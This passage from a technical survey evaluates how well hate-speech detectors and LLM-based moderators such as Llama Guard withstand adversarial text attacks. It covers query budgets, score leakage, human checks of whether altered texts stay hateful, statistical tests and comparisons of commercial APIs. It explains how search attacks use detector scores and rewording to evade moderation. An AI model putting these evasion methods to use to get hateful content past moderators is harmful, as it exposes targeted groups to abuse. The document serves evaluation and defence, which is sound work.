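| 100 | 55% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 85% |

Detector G looks more robust than Detector H when attackers have 1,000 queries, but with ten queries it lets through eight times as many texts. A news site that suspends accounts after a few rejected comments should prefer H, because few of its users will get more than ten tries. A company that expects attackers to practise on their own account with the same API has more reason to choose G. Publishing only the 1,000-query results would lead the news site to choose the wrong product.

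One run of each attack is enough to produce these figures. The tester runs the attack with the largest query limit, records the query at which each text first evaded detection, and then counts how many texts had done so by each smaller limit. Texts that never evaded detection stay in the denominator.

Some attacks cannot work with a small query budget. On a 66-word text, TextFooler would almost always fail if limited to ten queries, because it would still be finding out which words matter. Its low ASR would be weak evidence that the detector is robust, since an attacker with only ten queries would choose a different attack. For each budget, the tester should therefore report which attack did best.

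Budgets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts cover most cases, from someone who posts once to someone running software overnight. Yang and colleagues used budgets of one and three because repeated attempts can lead to rate limits, account restrictions or human review. With a single attempt, every system in their main comparison caught fewer than 17% of the altered texts in each category of harm, so a budget of 1,000 would add almost nothing for an attack that strong.

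### Scores, labels and explanations

Scores guide the search for inputs that fool the classifier, so a service that returns precise scores is easier to attack than one that returns only a label. It can therefore look weaker even if its classifier is just as robust.

Imagine that a vendor sells one model as two services. The first returns a score, and the second returns only "flagged" or "not flagged", using a threshold of 0.5. An attacker removes each word of a 60-word hateful text in turn. On the first service, the score stays near 0.91 for 59 of the words but drops to 0.74 for the other, which shows the attacker which word to change. The second service returns "flagged" all 60 times, so the attacker learns nothing. The first service would have a higher ASR at most budgets, even though both make the same decisions.

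This problem occurs in real panels, where many small changes that would move a score from Perspective or OpenAI would leave Azure's severity rating unchanged. A guard model's verdict provides even less information, though a tester who runs the model locally can often also get a probability.

The simplest remedy is to put a small program between the attack and each service, and have it report only whether the text scored above the threshold. Every search then has the same information. But attacks designed to use scores, such as TextFooler, work poorly with only labels, so the tester needs some that do not depend on scores. The attack by Yang and colleagues needs only a verdict of safe or unsafe, as does testing with texts altered in advance.

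Testers should also run the search with each service's normal output, to cover attackers who have an API account. If a service outperforms its rivals in that test but not when every search uses only labels, its advantage comes from revealing less. That advantage is real, but it may disappear if the vendor later adds scores to the output.

Explanations give an attacker even more information than scores do. In the study by Jian and colleagues, the moderators gave a short reason for each decision, and the rewriting software used these reasons to plan the next round. Few people who post on a platform get such detailed feedback, so the success rates after twelve rounds probably overstate what they could achieve in twelve tries.

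### Worst cases and what users write

Researchers disagree about how realistic an attack has to be. Some favour optimised attacks because people who want to spread hate will adapt, so a detector has to withstand the most effective changes they could find. Jian and colleagues argue that a fixed set of texts can show whether a moderator recognises familiar tricks, but not whether it holds up against users who revise their posts in response to its decisions. Others object that the software used for these attacks makes changes no person would write. Testing with such changes could lead a buyer to reject a good product because of a threat that hardly exists, or a vendor to work on the wrong weakness.

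Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, checked how often people write the variants that attack software produces. They listed every variant that each attack could make of about 3,000 offensive words and searched for these variants in 34 million comments on news articles. Only 7.1% of TextBugger's variants and 0.27% of DeepWordBug's appeared there. For five common offensive words, they also checked which variants at least 50 different people had used on Reddit, and found 52% of TextBugger's and none of DeepWordBug's.

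These percentages give every possible variant equal weight, including many that an attack would rarely produce. A spelling that nobody has used yet may still be easy to read, and someone could start using it at any time. But the percentages undermine any claim that DeepWordBug imitates ordinary users.

Le and colleagues also built an attack from alterations that people had written. Their software went through more than 18 million sentences, grouped spellings that sound alike, and collected over 600,000 variants. They then tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments. The precision they report is presumably the share of comments that Perspective flagged, since every comment was toxic. Perspective flagged 95% of the unaltered comments, 90% when a quarter of the words were replaced with randomly chosen human spellings, and 82% when half were. When a search chose the most damaging alterations from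 a pool that combined the human spellings with TextBugger's, Perspective flagged only 12%.

The search therefore caused most of the damage in that test, though the pool also contained some machine-made spellings. An attack built from realistic material is still unrealistic if software tries hundreds of combinations and keeps the best one.

Ye and colleagues tested Perspective on human spellings without searching for ones that would fool it. They replaced one important word in each toxic comment with a variant that people had used online, asked five crowdworkers to judge each result, and kept 1,339 of the 2,120 altered comments. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective flagged 81.4% of the original comments and 67.2% of the altered ones, so at least 17% of the comments it had originally flagged escaped detection once altered. This study does not independently support the earlier one, because Le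 and Lee worked on both and the spellings were collected by the same method. The placement of the variants was also artificial, because software chose which word to replace.

The posts that Jian and colleagues collected are more natural, because people wrote the whole text, including the disguise. Seven leading language models missed an average of 38.4% of the posts as written, and 80.3% after twelve rounds of rewriting. Even 38.4% overestimates the miss rate for altered posts in general, because every post in the collection had already got past a platform's moderation. The 80.3% is not an ASR as defined earlier, because it includes posts that the models missed before any rewriting. Of the posts that the models had caught, at least 68% were missed after rewriting.

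Alterations that users write do get past detectors, but much less often than optimised attacks do. They are still the better guide to what a moderation team will miss in an ordinary week, while optimised attacks are more useful for estimating what an organised campaign could do.

The gap may narrow over time because people copy what works. Jian and colleagues tuned one rewriting approach for each group of similar posts. The average success rate was above 80% in 139 of 229 groups, so a single approach can work for many posts, and someone who discovered it could share it.

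An optimised attack does not reveal the true worst case either. In tests by Yang and colleagues, three standard attacks got only 8% to 10% of the texts past GPT-4o, which made it look very robust, but a single change in how the texts were presented got more than 95% past it. A study that included only character and word changes would have missed this weakness. Testers should describe their highest ASR as the result of the strongest attack they tried, and include at least one attack from each family.

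A tester with little time should start with user-written alterations and send identical copies to every detector. That takes one query per text and fits within a free quota. The tester can then search for attacks on each detector separately, using a smaller shared set of texts and fixed budgets, and reducing all detectors' output to labels.

Lists of English misspellings will not work for other languages. Le and colleagues' method of grouping spellings by sound was designed for English, and the Chinese posts contained disguises that depend on how Chinese characters sound and how they divide into parts. A publisher can collect local examples from posts its moderators have removed. But those records contain only the disguises that somebody noticed, so the publisher should add posts that its filter passed and readers later reported.

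## Checking that an altered text is still hateful

An attack can get a text past a detector by removing what made it hateful. Suppose a sentence says that members of a religion should not teach children, and the attack software replaces the religion's name with a related word that doesn't refer to a group of people. The new sentence no longer attacks people for who they are, so leaving it unflagged is correct. It still counts as an escape in the attack success rate (ASR), because the ASR depends only on the detector's output. An escape is a detector failure only if people still read the altered text as hateful towards the same group.

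The problem is common because attacks often alter the names of groups. Shen and colleagues measured how much individual words influenced the three detectors they attacked. "Gay" was the most influential word for all three, and each detector's top 15 included at least five other words for groups.

### What software can measure

Shen and colleagues used four automatic measures of the quality of altered texts. The simplest is the share of words changed, which doesn't show whether the changes affected the meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), a report by a team in a competition to fool misinformation detectors, gives an example in which the team's software turned a professional athlete into a professional maid. This changed only one word in five, but it changed the sentence's claim.

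Sentence-embedding similarity comes closer to measuring meaning. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. For two lists *u* and *v*, the software calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| × |*v*|)

Identical texts have a similarity score of 1, but two sentences that contradict each other can also score highly if they share most of their words. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) had to raise the minimum similarity to 0.98 before people agreed, on average, that an attack had preserved the meaning of film and restaurant reviews. That cut-off may not suit other models, because their scores are on different scales.

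Meteor, a measure designed for grading machine translation, compares two texts by matching their words. It gives low scores to good rewordings and high scores to texts in which only the decisive word has changed.

Perplexity measures how hard a language model finds it to predict each word from the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per word)

A low value indicates fluent writing. The calculation doesn't use the original text, so it cannot detect a change in meaning. The annotation guidelines in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) include a sentence in which replacing "destroy" with "save" sounds more natural than replacing it with "knock", but reverses the meaning.

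The measures can disagree about which attack produces the best text. These are the results for Perspective from the rerun of HateBench by Becker and colleagues:

| Measure | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | PWWS | TextFooler | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words changed (lower is better) | 12.6% | 20.8% | 13.1% | 11.9% | Not reported |
| Sentence similarity (higher is better) | 0.776 | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.871 | 0.549 |
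| Meteor (higher is better) | 0.857 | 0.913 | 0.935 | 0.903 | 0.372 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 256 | 110 | 131 | 110 | 70 |

A different attack scores best on each measure. Shen and colleagues had concluded that word-level attacks mostly produce the best text, but Becker and colleagues argue that the measures do not clearly show which attack is best.

Meteor was especially misleading in the original study. PWWS had the highest Meteor score of the five attacks against every detector, yet human annotators found that it preserved the hate less often than any other attack except paraphrasing. PWWS changes few words, but they are often the words that make the text hateful.

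A language model can also judge how well an altered text preserves the original meaning. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for rewording questions, combines this judge with edit distance, a measure of how many characters differ between two texts. Edit distance shows whether the judge approves texts only because they have barely changed. But the judge gave low ratings to texts with heavy character changes, although the paper argues that readers can still understand them. A judge that cannot read disguised words shares the detector's weakness and would miss some of the successful attacks that a robustness test is meant to find.

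### What people found in HateBench

Three of HateBench's authors read 30 altered texts for each combination of attack and detector, 450 in all. They counted a text as equivalently hateful only if it was still hateful and still targeted the same identity group. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.788, just below the recommended minimum of 0.8.

| Attack | Perspective | OpenAI text-moderation | TweetHate |
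|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 76.0% | 87.5% | 81.0% |
| TextBugger | 84.6% | 88.5% | 100.0% |
| PWWS | 71.4% | 83.3% | 76.9% |
| TextFooler | 73.3% | 92.6% | 85.7% |
| TextFooler, identity words left alone | 95.4% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase | 34.8% | 44.4% | 39.1% |

Most of these percentages cannot be shares of 30 texts. For example, 34.8% matches 8 out of 23 but no other fraction with a denominator of 30 or less. The denominators that fit are close to the number of evasions expected from each attack's ASR, so the annotators probably counted only the texts that had evaded the detector.

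Texts stopped being equivalently hateful mainly because the attack had altered the words for the targeted group. The researchers therefore ran TextFooler again without letting it change those words, and the share of texts that stayed equivalently hateful rose to at least 95% for every detector.

In their rerun, Becker and colleagues reported the two judgements separately for ten texts per attack and detector. Of the 120 texts produced by attacks other than paraphrasing and the restricted version of TextFooler, 117 were still hateful, but only 100 still targeted the same group. Eighteen were hateful but had lost their original target. The usual rule counts these as failed attacks, but if they targeted another group, the detector had still missed hate speech. A tester should therefore report both judgements as well as the combined rate.

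In the rerun, the share of paraphrased texts that were equivalently hateful was 30% for Perspective, 70% for omni-moderation and 80% for TweetHate. A result of 8 out of 10 has a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94%, so the two studies may disagree less than the gap between their percentages implies.

Attacks on misinformation detectors have done much worse when people checked the results. In the competition that OpenFact's team entered, annotators judged that only 11% of the team's altered texts kept their meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that 7% of another team's altered texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Both teams' attacks had scored much better on automatic measures. These rates probably do not apply to hate speech, because changing one fact can completely change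 a news claim, while an insult can lose several details and still be insulting.

### Adjusting the success rate

The adjusted success rate is the share of eligible samples that evade the detector and are still equivalently hateful:

adjusted success rate = ASR × equivalently hateful rate among the texts that escaped

These results for Perspective are based on the HateBench figures. The ranges reflect only the uncertainty from checking a small number of texts, and would be wider if they included the uncertainty in the ASR.

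| Attack | ASR | Equivalently hateful rate | Adjusted success rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.966 | 0.733 | 0.71 | 0.54–0.83 |
| TextFooler, identity words left alone | 0.852 | 0.954 | 0.81 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Paraphrase | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.29 | 0.15–0.45 |

The adjustment reverses the ranking of the two versions of TextFooler. The unrestricted version can make every change that the restricted one can, but TextFooler stops as soon as a text gets past the detector, and altering the group's name is often a quick way to achieve that. The restricted version has to keep searching for a change that leaves the target intact.

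The reversal could still be due to chance. The unrestricted rate of 73.3% is 22 texts out of 30, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 86%. The restricted rate is closest to 21 out of 22, with an interval of about 78% to 99%. The restricted version also had higher adjusted rates against the other two detectors, text-moderation (0.92 vs. 0.90) and TweetHate (0.95 vs. 0.84). In the rerun, it again did better against Perspective (0.86 vs. 0.77) and did better against omni-moderation (0.83 vs. 0.69), but it did slightly worse against TweetHate (0.83 vs. 0.88).

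There is firmer evidence that paraphrasing is much weaker than TextFooler against Perspective. Paraphrasing's range lies entirely below the ranges of both versions of TextFooler, and the rerun produced a similar adjusted rate of 0.25.

Multiplying the two rates gives an accurate adjusted rate only if the checked texts are representative of all the texts that escaped. Suppose 80 of 100 eligible samples escape, half of them short and half long. After the attack, 20% of the short texts and 90% of the long ones are still hateful, so the true adjusted rate is 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44. If the tester checks 24 long texts and only 6 short ones, the measured equivalently hateful rate will be about 76%, and the adjusted rate will be about 0.61.

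Testers should therefore draw the sample at random from the escapes, separately for each attack and detector. They should leave out altered texts that the detector still flagged, because the ASR already excludes them. If annotators can check every escape, the tester doesn't need to multiply and can instead divide the number of escaped texts that are still equivalently hateful by the number of eligible samples.

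### What to ask, and whom

Annotators should judge the altered text before they see the original. Someone who has just read the original knows what a misspelled word is supposed to be, and may overestimate how well other people would understand it. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a study of attacks on sentiment classifiers, showed people only the altered text when asking about its sentiment.

Annotators can first say whether the altered text is hateful and type the name of the group it attacks, then see the original and decide whether the target is the same. Typed answers help check whether people understood as much as they say they did. In the reader study by Yang and colleagues, some participants who said they fully recognised the harmful content could identify only a word or two of it, and others copied words from the survey question.

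The wording of the questions also matters. Morris and colleagues object to asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, below their proposed minimum of 4. When they tightened the attack's rules to bring the average to about 4, its success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on each of three sets of reviews.

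An altered text can lose some of its meaning and remain just as hateful, so asking whether it keeps its meaning is not quite the right test for hate speech. Ratings of overall quality also can't replace asking people directly whether the text is hateful. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), people rated TextFooler's texts as the most natural and the most similar to the originals, but a different attack preserved the sentiment better.

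An altered text can still be hateful when it looks unnatural, because an insult can hurt its target even when the disguise is obvious. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) argues, by contrast, that attacks have little effect on people who can tell that a computer altered the text. This makes sense for a phishing email, which has to win the reader's trust, but an insult can work without it.

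#### Blinding and controls

Annotators should not know which texts an attack has altered, or which attack altered them. This is easier to arrange with outside annotators than with a study's authors, who also have an interest in the result. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed each of 378 people five altered reviews mixed with five unaltered ones, and never two versions of the same review. Participants gave the expected label, positive or negative, to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. Because they disagreed with the expected label for 11% of the unaltered reviews, the 28% disagreement on altered reviews cannot all be attributed to the attacks.

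The mix also needs harmless texts, because a warning about hate speech could lead annotators to label harmless texts as hateful. Yang and colleagues tested for this by giving 247 people only harmless texts, with the same warnings as in the main study. In two versions of the survey, participants called 2.7% and 3.4% of the texts harmful. A hate speech test should alter some of its harmless texts in the same way as the hateful ones, or annotators may learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of hate.

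When annotators compare altered texts with originals, some pairs should contain the same text twice, as in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), to measure how often people report a difference that does not exist. An entry test can screen out careless annotators. *Elephant in the Room* required annotators to score at least 80% on ten questions with known answers, and then put one more such question on every page of ten.

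#### Readers who know the language of the group

Annotators also need to understand how people write about the targeted group online. The annotators for *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) were all native or highly proficient English speakers, and they could look up unfamiliar abbreviations and cultural references. But language skills may not be enough. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) warns that some of its annotators may not have known that members of a group can reclaim an offensive word and use it harmlessly among themselves.

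At least one annotator for each text should therefore belong to the group that the text targets. This would be hard to arrange for 34 groups, the number HateBench covered, so a tester with a small budget should cover fewer. Members of a group may also disagree, so one person cannot speak for all of them. The tester should publish the individual answers alongside the majority decision, unless someone could use them to identify an annotator.

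### How many texts to check

If the true rate is around 80%, the margin of error on the equivalently hateful rate is about 15 percentage points with 30 texts, 8 with 100 and 5 with 250. A reasonable minimum is 100 escapes for each attack and detector, or all of them if there are fewer. Each text needs at least three annotators, so that a majority can settle disagreements.

In HateBench, each of the five standard attacks produced between about 80 and 120 altered texts that escaped each detector, so the annotators could have checked all of them by reading about 1,500 texts instead of 450. At one minute per text, this would take three annotators about 77 hours in total, not counting any controls. A tester without that much time should check fewer attacks thoroughly, because 30 texts per attack are too few to distinguish attacks with similar results.

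### Protecting the annotators

Almost all of those 77 hours would be spent reading hate speech. Shen and colleagues did the annotation themselves to avoid exposing anyone else to it, but researchers can be harmed too. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (2022) recommends that a team assess the risks to everyone involved before starting, share the work, check in with one another often and have psychological support in place. Programmers can build and test their software with dummy text, so they read the real material only when necessary.

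*NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) recommends that annotators work no more than three hours a day, take regular breaks, know the purpose of the research and have meetings where they can raise problems. The guide says these precautions are enough to protect annotators' mental health, but the evidence for that is thin. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) found no earlier research on how frequent exposure to hate speech affects annotators. Three hours is a sensible upper limit, but nobody has shown that it is safe. If three annotators split the 77 hours of work equally, each would need nearly nine working days at that limit.

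Annotators need to be able to skip a text or leave the study without losing pay for the work they have done. But they usually have to read a text before deciding to skip it, so a warning should describe the kinds of content in advance. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of comments about gender, warned annotators to expect misogyny, transphobia and references to gender-based violence. Annotators for *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* could also divide their time between toxic texts and unrelated tasks. The harmless controls in a robustness test provide some similar relief.

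A small pilot can reveal problems before many annotators are exposed to harmful language. For *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), researchers ran pilots with 20 and 100 people before the main study. After each task in the pilots and the main study, they asked annotators whether the harmful language had affected their wellbeing more than similar work without it. Annotators could also describe any concerns in a text box.

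Annotators from the targeted groups need particular care because the texts are about them. A tester has to know which group they belong to, but not what abuse they have suffered. *GENDIS* did not require annotators to disclose such experiences. It also reported sensitive personal characteristics only for the annotators as a whole, because even a few details could identify someone in a small panel.

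Few studies document any of these measures. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, found only two papers that discussed emotional support for annotators. A robustness study should report its daily limits, the support it offered and how many annotators left early, so that later testers can learn which precautions work.

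## What side-by-side tests have found

Few researchers have run the same attacks on several moderation systems. The fullest results come from HateBench, in which Shen and colleagues chose three of the eight detectors they studied and ran five attacks on each, starting from the same 120 hateful texts.

| Attack success rate (ASR) | Perspective | OpenAI text-moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
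| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 0.782 | 0.728 | 0.758 |
| TextBugger (misspellings and synonyms) | 0.849 | 0.833 | 0.783 |
| PWWS (synonyms) | 0.933 | 0.903 | 0.883 |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| Paraphrase | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.833 |

TextFooler defeated all three detectors almost completely; going by its success rates, each detector still flagged only three or four texts afterwards. The two commercial systems did no better than the free model, TweetHate. Averaged over the five attacks, TweetHate had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.846, compared with 0.871 for Perspective and 0.875 for text-moderation. Only one free model was tested, so these results can't be generalized to other free models.

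Attack success rates depended more on the attack than on the detector. For each detector, the rate was 18 to 25 percentage points higher under TextFooler than under DeepWordBug. The three detectors' rates were within 7 points of one another under every attack except paraphrasing.

### Which differences are more than chance

Another 120 texts would have given somewhat different rates. The usual estimate of this sampling error, for *n* eligible samples, is:

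margin of error = 1.96 × √(ASR × (1 − ASR) ÷ *n*)

With an ASR of 0.85 on 120 texts, the margin of error is 0.064, so the ASR across all similar texts is probably between 0.79 and 0.91.

The formula fails when the ASR is close to 0 or 1. For TweetHate's 0.975, it gives an upper limit above 1, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that calculates it. For TextFooler, the 95% Wilson intervals are 0.92 to 0.99 for Perspective and 0.93 to 0.99 for each of the other two detectors.

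Comparing two such intervals wastes information when both detectors started from the same texts. Some texts are easy to disguise and will get past almost anything, so they reveal little about which detector is better. McNemar's test ignores them. It uses only *b*, the number of texts that escape the first detector but not the second, and *c*, the number that escape the second but not the first:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

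A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Texts on which the two detectors agree carry no information about a difference between them, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) also uses the test to compare two classifiers on one test set. When *b* + *c* is below 25, Chandrahas's software switches to an exact calculation.

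In this invented example, an attack on 120 texts has an ASR of 85% against Detector J and 75% against Detector K. The two columns show different ways this could happen.

| | Same texts tend to escape | Different texts escape |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped both detectors | 90 | 78 |
| Escaped J only (*b*) | 12 | 24 |
| Escaped K only (*c*) | 0 | 12 |
| Escaped neither | 18 | 6 |
| p-value | 0.0005 | 0.07 |

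The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the detectors were equally robust. In the first column, every disagreement favours K, which would very rarely happen by chance. In the second, J catches 12 texts that K misses, so the evidence that K is more robust is much weaker. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a tester publishes only the two ASRs.

The rates in HateBench limit what a paired test could find, although they do not show which texts escaped which detector. The difference between the TextFooler and DeepWordBug attacks is significant for all three detectors, however the texts overlap. DeepWordBug left 31 texts flagged by text-moderation and TextFooler left 3, which gives a McNemar's statistic of at least 21. For the other two detectors, the statistic is at least 14. Under TextFooler, too few texts stayed flagged for any overlap to produce a significant difference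 between two detectors.

Paraphrasing is the uncertain case. After paraphrasing, text-moderation still flagged about 7 of 114 texts and TweetHate 20 of 120. The p-value could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.19, depending on how much the two detectors' results overlap. The table also allows 15 comparisons between detectors, which makes it more likely that at least one gap is due to chance. Holm's correction, a standard adjustment for this, requires the smallest of the 15 p-values to be below 0.0033. Even a real gap would be hard to interpret, because fewer than half of the paraphrases were as hateful as the originals.

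None of the other gaps between detectors is close to significant in an unpaired test, the only kind possible with the published rates. Chandrahas points out that an unpaired test is conservative when the same items tend to be hard for every system, so a few small differences may be real. Results from large test sets still need correction for multiple comparisons. When Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine language models on 14,042 exam questions, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 possible comparisons.

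To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 80% and 85%, an unpaired test needs about 900 texts per detector. A paired test needs only about 310 if the detectors disagree on a tenth of the texts.

### A second group's rerun

Becker and colleagues, a separate group, reran the tests with the original attack software and published the results in September 2026. They attacked omni-moderation instead of text-moderation, so only the results for Perspective and TweetHate can be compared directly. The table includes the restricted version of TextFooler, which does not change identity words. "New texts" are 120 hateful texts from the collection that Becker and colleagues generated.

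| Attack | Perspective: published | Rerun | New texts | TweetHate: published | Rerun | New texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.782 | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.681 |
| TextBugger | 0.849 | 0.866 | 0.892 | 0.783 | 0.775 | 0.655 |
| PWWS | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.817 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.882 |
| TextFooler | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.917 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| TextFooler, restricted | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.808 | 0.952 | 0.917 | 0.933 |
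| Paraphrase | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.842 | 0.833 | 0.883 | 0.833 |

The rerun closely matched the published rates on the same texts. Becker and colleagues applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 12 differences by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases, and found no significant shift (p = 0.44). The rank correlation between the two sets of rates was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order.

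The average size of the differences was only 0.013, which is more convincing evidence of agreement than the p-value. The p-value alone would be weak evidence, because the Wilcoxon test would also give a high p-value if half the rates had risen by 0.2 and the other half had fallen by 0.2.

The rates for PWWS and TextFooler were identical to three decimal places, probably because these attacks follow fixed rules and neither detector had changed much. The largest difference was 0.050, for paraphrasing against TweetHate, although the paper's text gives 0.035 as the largest. Some variation in the paraphrasing results is unsurprising because a language model writes the paraphrases and can word them differently each time.

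The rerun used the same 120 texts, so the close agreement confirms that the original measurements were repeatable, but not that the texts were representative. The margin of error is still six points, because it describes how much the ASR might change with different texts.

The new texts are a better test of that. Their ASRs differed from the published ones by an average of 0.047 for Perspective and 0.038 for TweetHate. Becker and colleagues saw no consistent direction in the changes, though seven of the 12 rates fell, three rose and two stayed the same. Chance could explain most of the differences, because two random samples of 120 texts would differ by an average of about 0.037 even if the true ASR were 0.85 for both.

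The two studies suggest that Perspective and TweetHate have different weaknesses. TweetHate had a lower ASR than Perspective under both attacks that use misspellings, but a higher one under both versions of TextFooler. This held in the original sample, the new texts and a fresh sample from the original collection. Most of the individual gaps are small, but on the new texts TextBugger's ASR was 24 points lower against TweetHate than against Perspective, far more than chance would explain. TweetHate may cope better with misspellings because its training data came from Twitter. A single average for each detector would hide this difference, which could matter to a publisher whose users mostly disguise words by misspelling them.

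### Texts prepared on an imitation

The ranking is even less stable for the texts that Shen and colleagues tuned on local imitations. They built two imitations of each detector, one from BERT and one from RoBERTa, two language models that developers often adapt into classifiers, and ran TextFooler on them. These are the ASRs against the real detectors:

| Imitation based on | Perspective | OpenAI text-moderation | TweetHate |
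|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.471 | 0.327 | 0.496 |
| BERT | 0.378 | 0.254 | 0.208 |

TweetHate looks like the easiest detector to evade in the first row and the hardest in the second. It is based on RoBERTa, so the RoBERTa imitation probably shares more of its weaknesses than the BERT imitation does. Becker and colleagues found the same reversal when they repeated the test on the original texts, where TweetHate's ASR was 0.597 with the RoBERTa imitation and 0.202 with the BERT one.

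Testing with RoBERTa alone would have penalised TweetHate for its design. Text-moderation did 12 to 14 points better than Perspective in both rows. This is some evidence that it was harder to attack indirectly, but it showed no such advantage against direct attacks.

### Four commercial APIs and reworded comments

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, compared a wider range of commercial products: OpenAI's text-moderation, Perspective, Google's Cloud Natural Language and a moderation model from the AI company Clarifai. They used four subsets of a large collection of online comments released by Jigsaw, which were about gender, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation. They also used 1,147 political comments that they had collected from Reddit.

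They rewrote the comments in two ways, either using software to translate one sentence of each comment into German and back, or using GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword the whole comment. Neither method involved querying the APIs, so all four received the same texts, which weren't tuned to any one API's weaknesses.

For OpenAI, Achara and Chhabra used the service's overall flag. For the other three, they counted a comment as flagged if any category scored at least 0.5. Their measure of robustness was the change in the share of comments flagged:

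change = |share flagged before rewriting − share flagged after rewriting|

These are the changes after GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded the comments, in percentage points:

| Comments | OpenAI | Perspective | Google | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 20.1 | 7.3 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Ethnicity | 28.3 | 10.2 | 16.2 | 5.4 |
| Disability | 21.4 | 11.0 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| Sexual orientation | 31.8 | 14.4 | 14.6 | 8.9 |
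| Reddit politics | 20.1 | 14.0 | 17.4 | 12.8 |

Translation had much less effect, changing results by 1.3 to 6.4 points. Achara and Chhabra conclude that OpenAI's service was the least robust to both kinds of rewriting and Clarifai's the most, but this is broadly true only of the rewording. Translation changed Google's results more than OpenAI's on the Reddit comments, and changed Perspective's less than Clarifai's on four of the five sets.

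The measure can also rank services differently from an ASR because its denominator is all comments, including those the service never flagged. Suppose one service flags 100 of 1,000 comments and loses every flag after rewriting, while another flags 600 and loses 200. The first changes by 10 points and the second by 20, so the first looks more robust. But if all the flagged comments were hateful, the first service's ASR would be 100% and the second's would be 33%.

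Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. If 50 flagged comments become unflagged and 50 others become flagged, the number of flagged comments stays the same, although the service has reversed 100 decisions. This seems to have affected Google's results for the reworded Reddit comments, where rewording had a similar effect on flagged and unflagged comments.

Other figures in the paper show that the measure can obscure how many comments escape detection. After rewording, 65% of the Reddit comments that OpenAI's service had originally flagged escaped, which the table shows as a change of 20.1 points. Most of the comments that Clarifai's service had flagged also escaped, although its change of 12.8 points was the smallest of the four.

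Even the 65% is not an attack success rate for hate speech, because the researchers labelled the Reddit comments for political leaning, not hate, and some of the rewriting made comments milder. When Achara and Chhabra checked a selection of harmful comments by hand, they found that rewriting had made 19 of 200 from the Jigsaw data and 16 of 100 from Reddit harmless, so a service was right to stop flagging those.

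OpenAI's service changed its decisions more often on balance than the others did when comments became more polite. In tests without evasion attacks, Hartmann and colleagues rated OpenAI's and Amazon's services slightly better than the other three they compared.

### Moderators built on language models

*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) tested how well two moderators built on large language models resist altered spellings and synonyms: the guard model Llama Guard and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, the latter running with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It compared both with OpenAI's text-moderation and Detoxify Unbiased. Moderators built on large language models might be expected to resist such changes, since they have learned from far more varied text than older classifiers.

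Researchers ran 25 versions of published attacks against three detectors they had trained themselves, which produced about 940,000 altered texts. They removed duplicates and used software to discard texts that were ungrammatical, unnatural or no longer toxic, which left 264,672. In random samples of 200, human annotators judged 89% of the texts toxic before filtering and 94% after.

The researchers then sent the same texts from this collection to all four systems. They also altered harmless texts so that the researchers' own detectors would label them toxic, and measured how many the four systems flagged. The Jigsaw texts come from Wikipedia discussion pages.

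| System | Toxic texts missed: Jigsaw | Toxic texts missed: tweets | Harmless texts flagged: Jigsaw | Harmless texts flagged: tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | 8.9% | 7.3% | 60.3% | 49.6% |
| OpenAI text-moderation | 21.7% | 36.4% | 33.4% | 2.4% |
| Detoxify Unbiased | 36.2% | 36.1% | 81.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama Guard | 77.2% | 67.4% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

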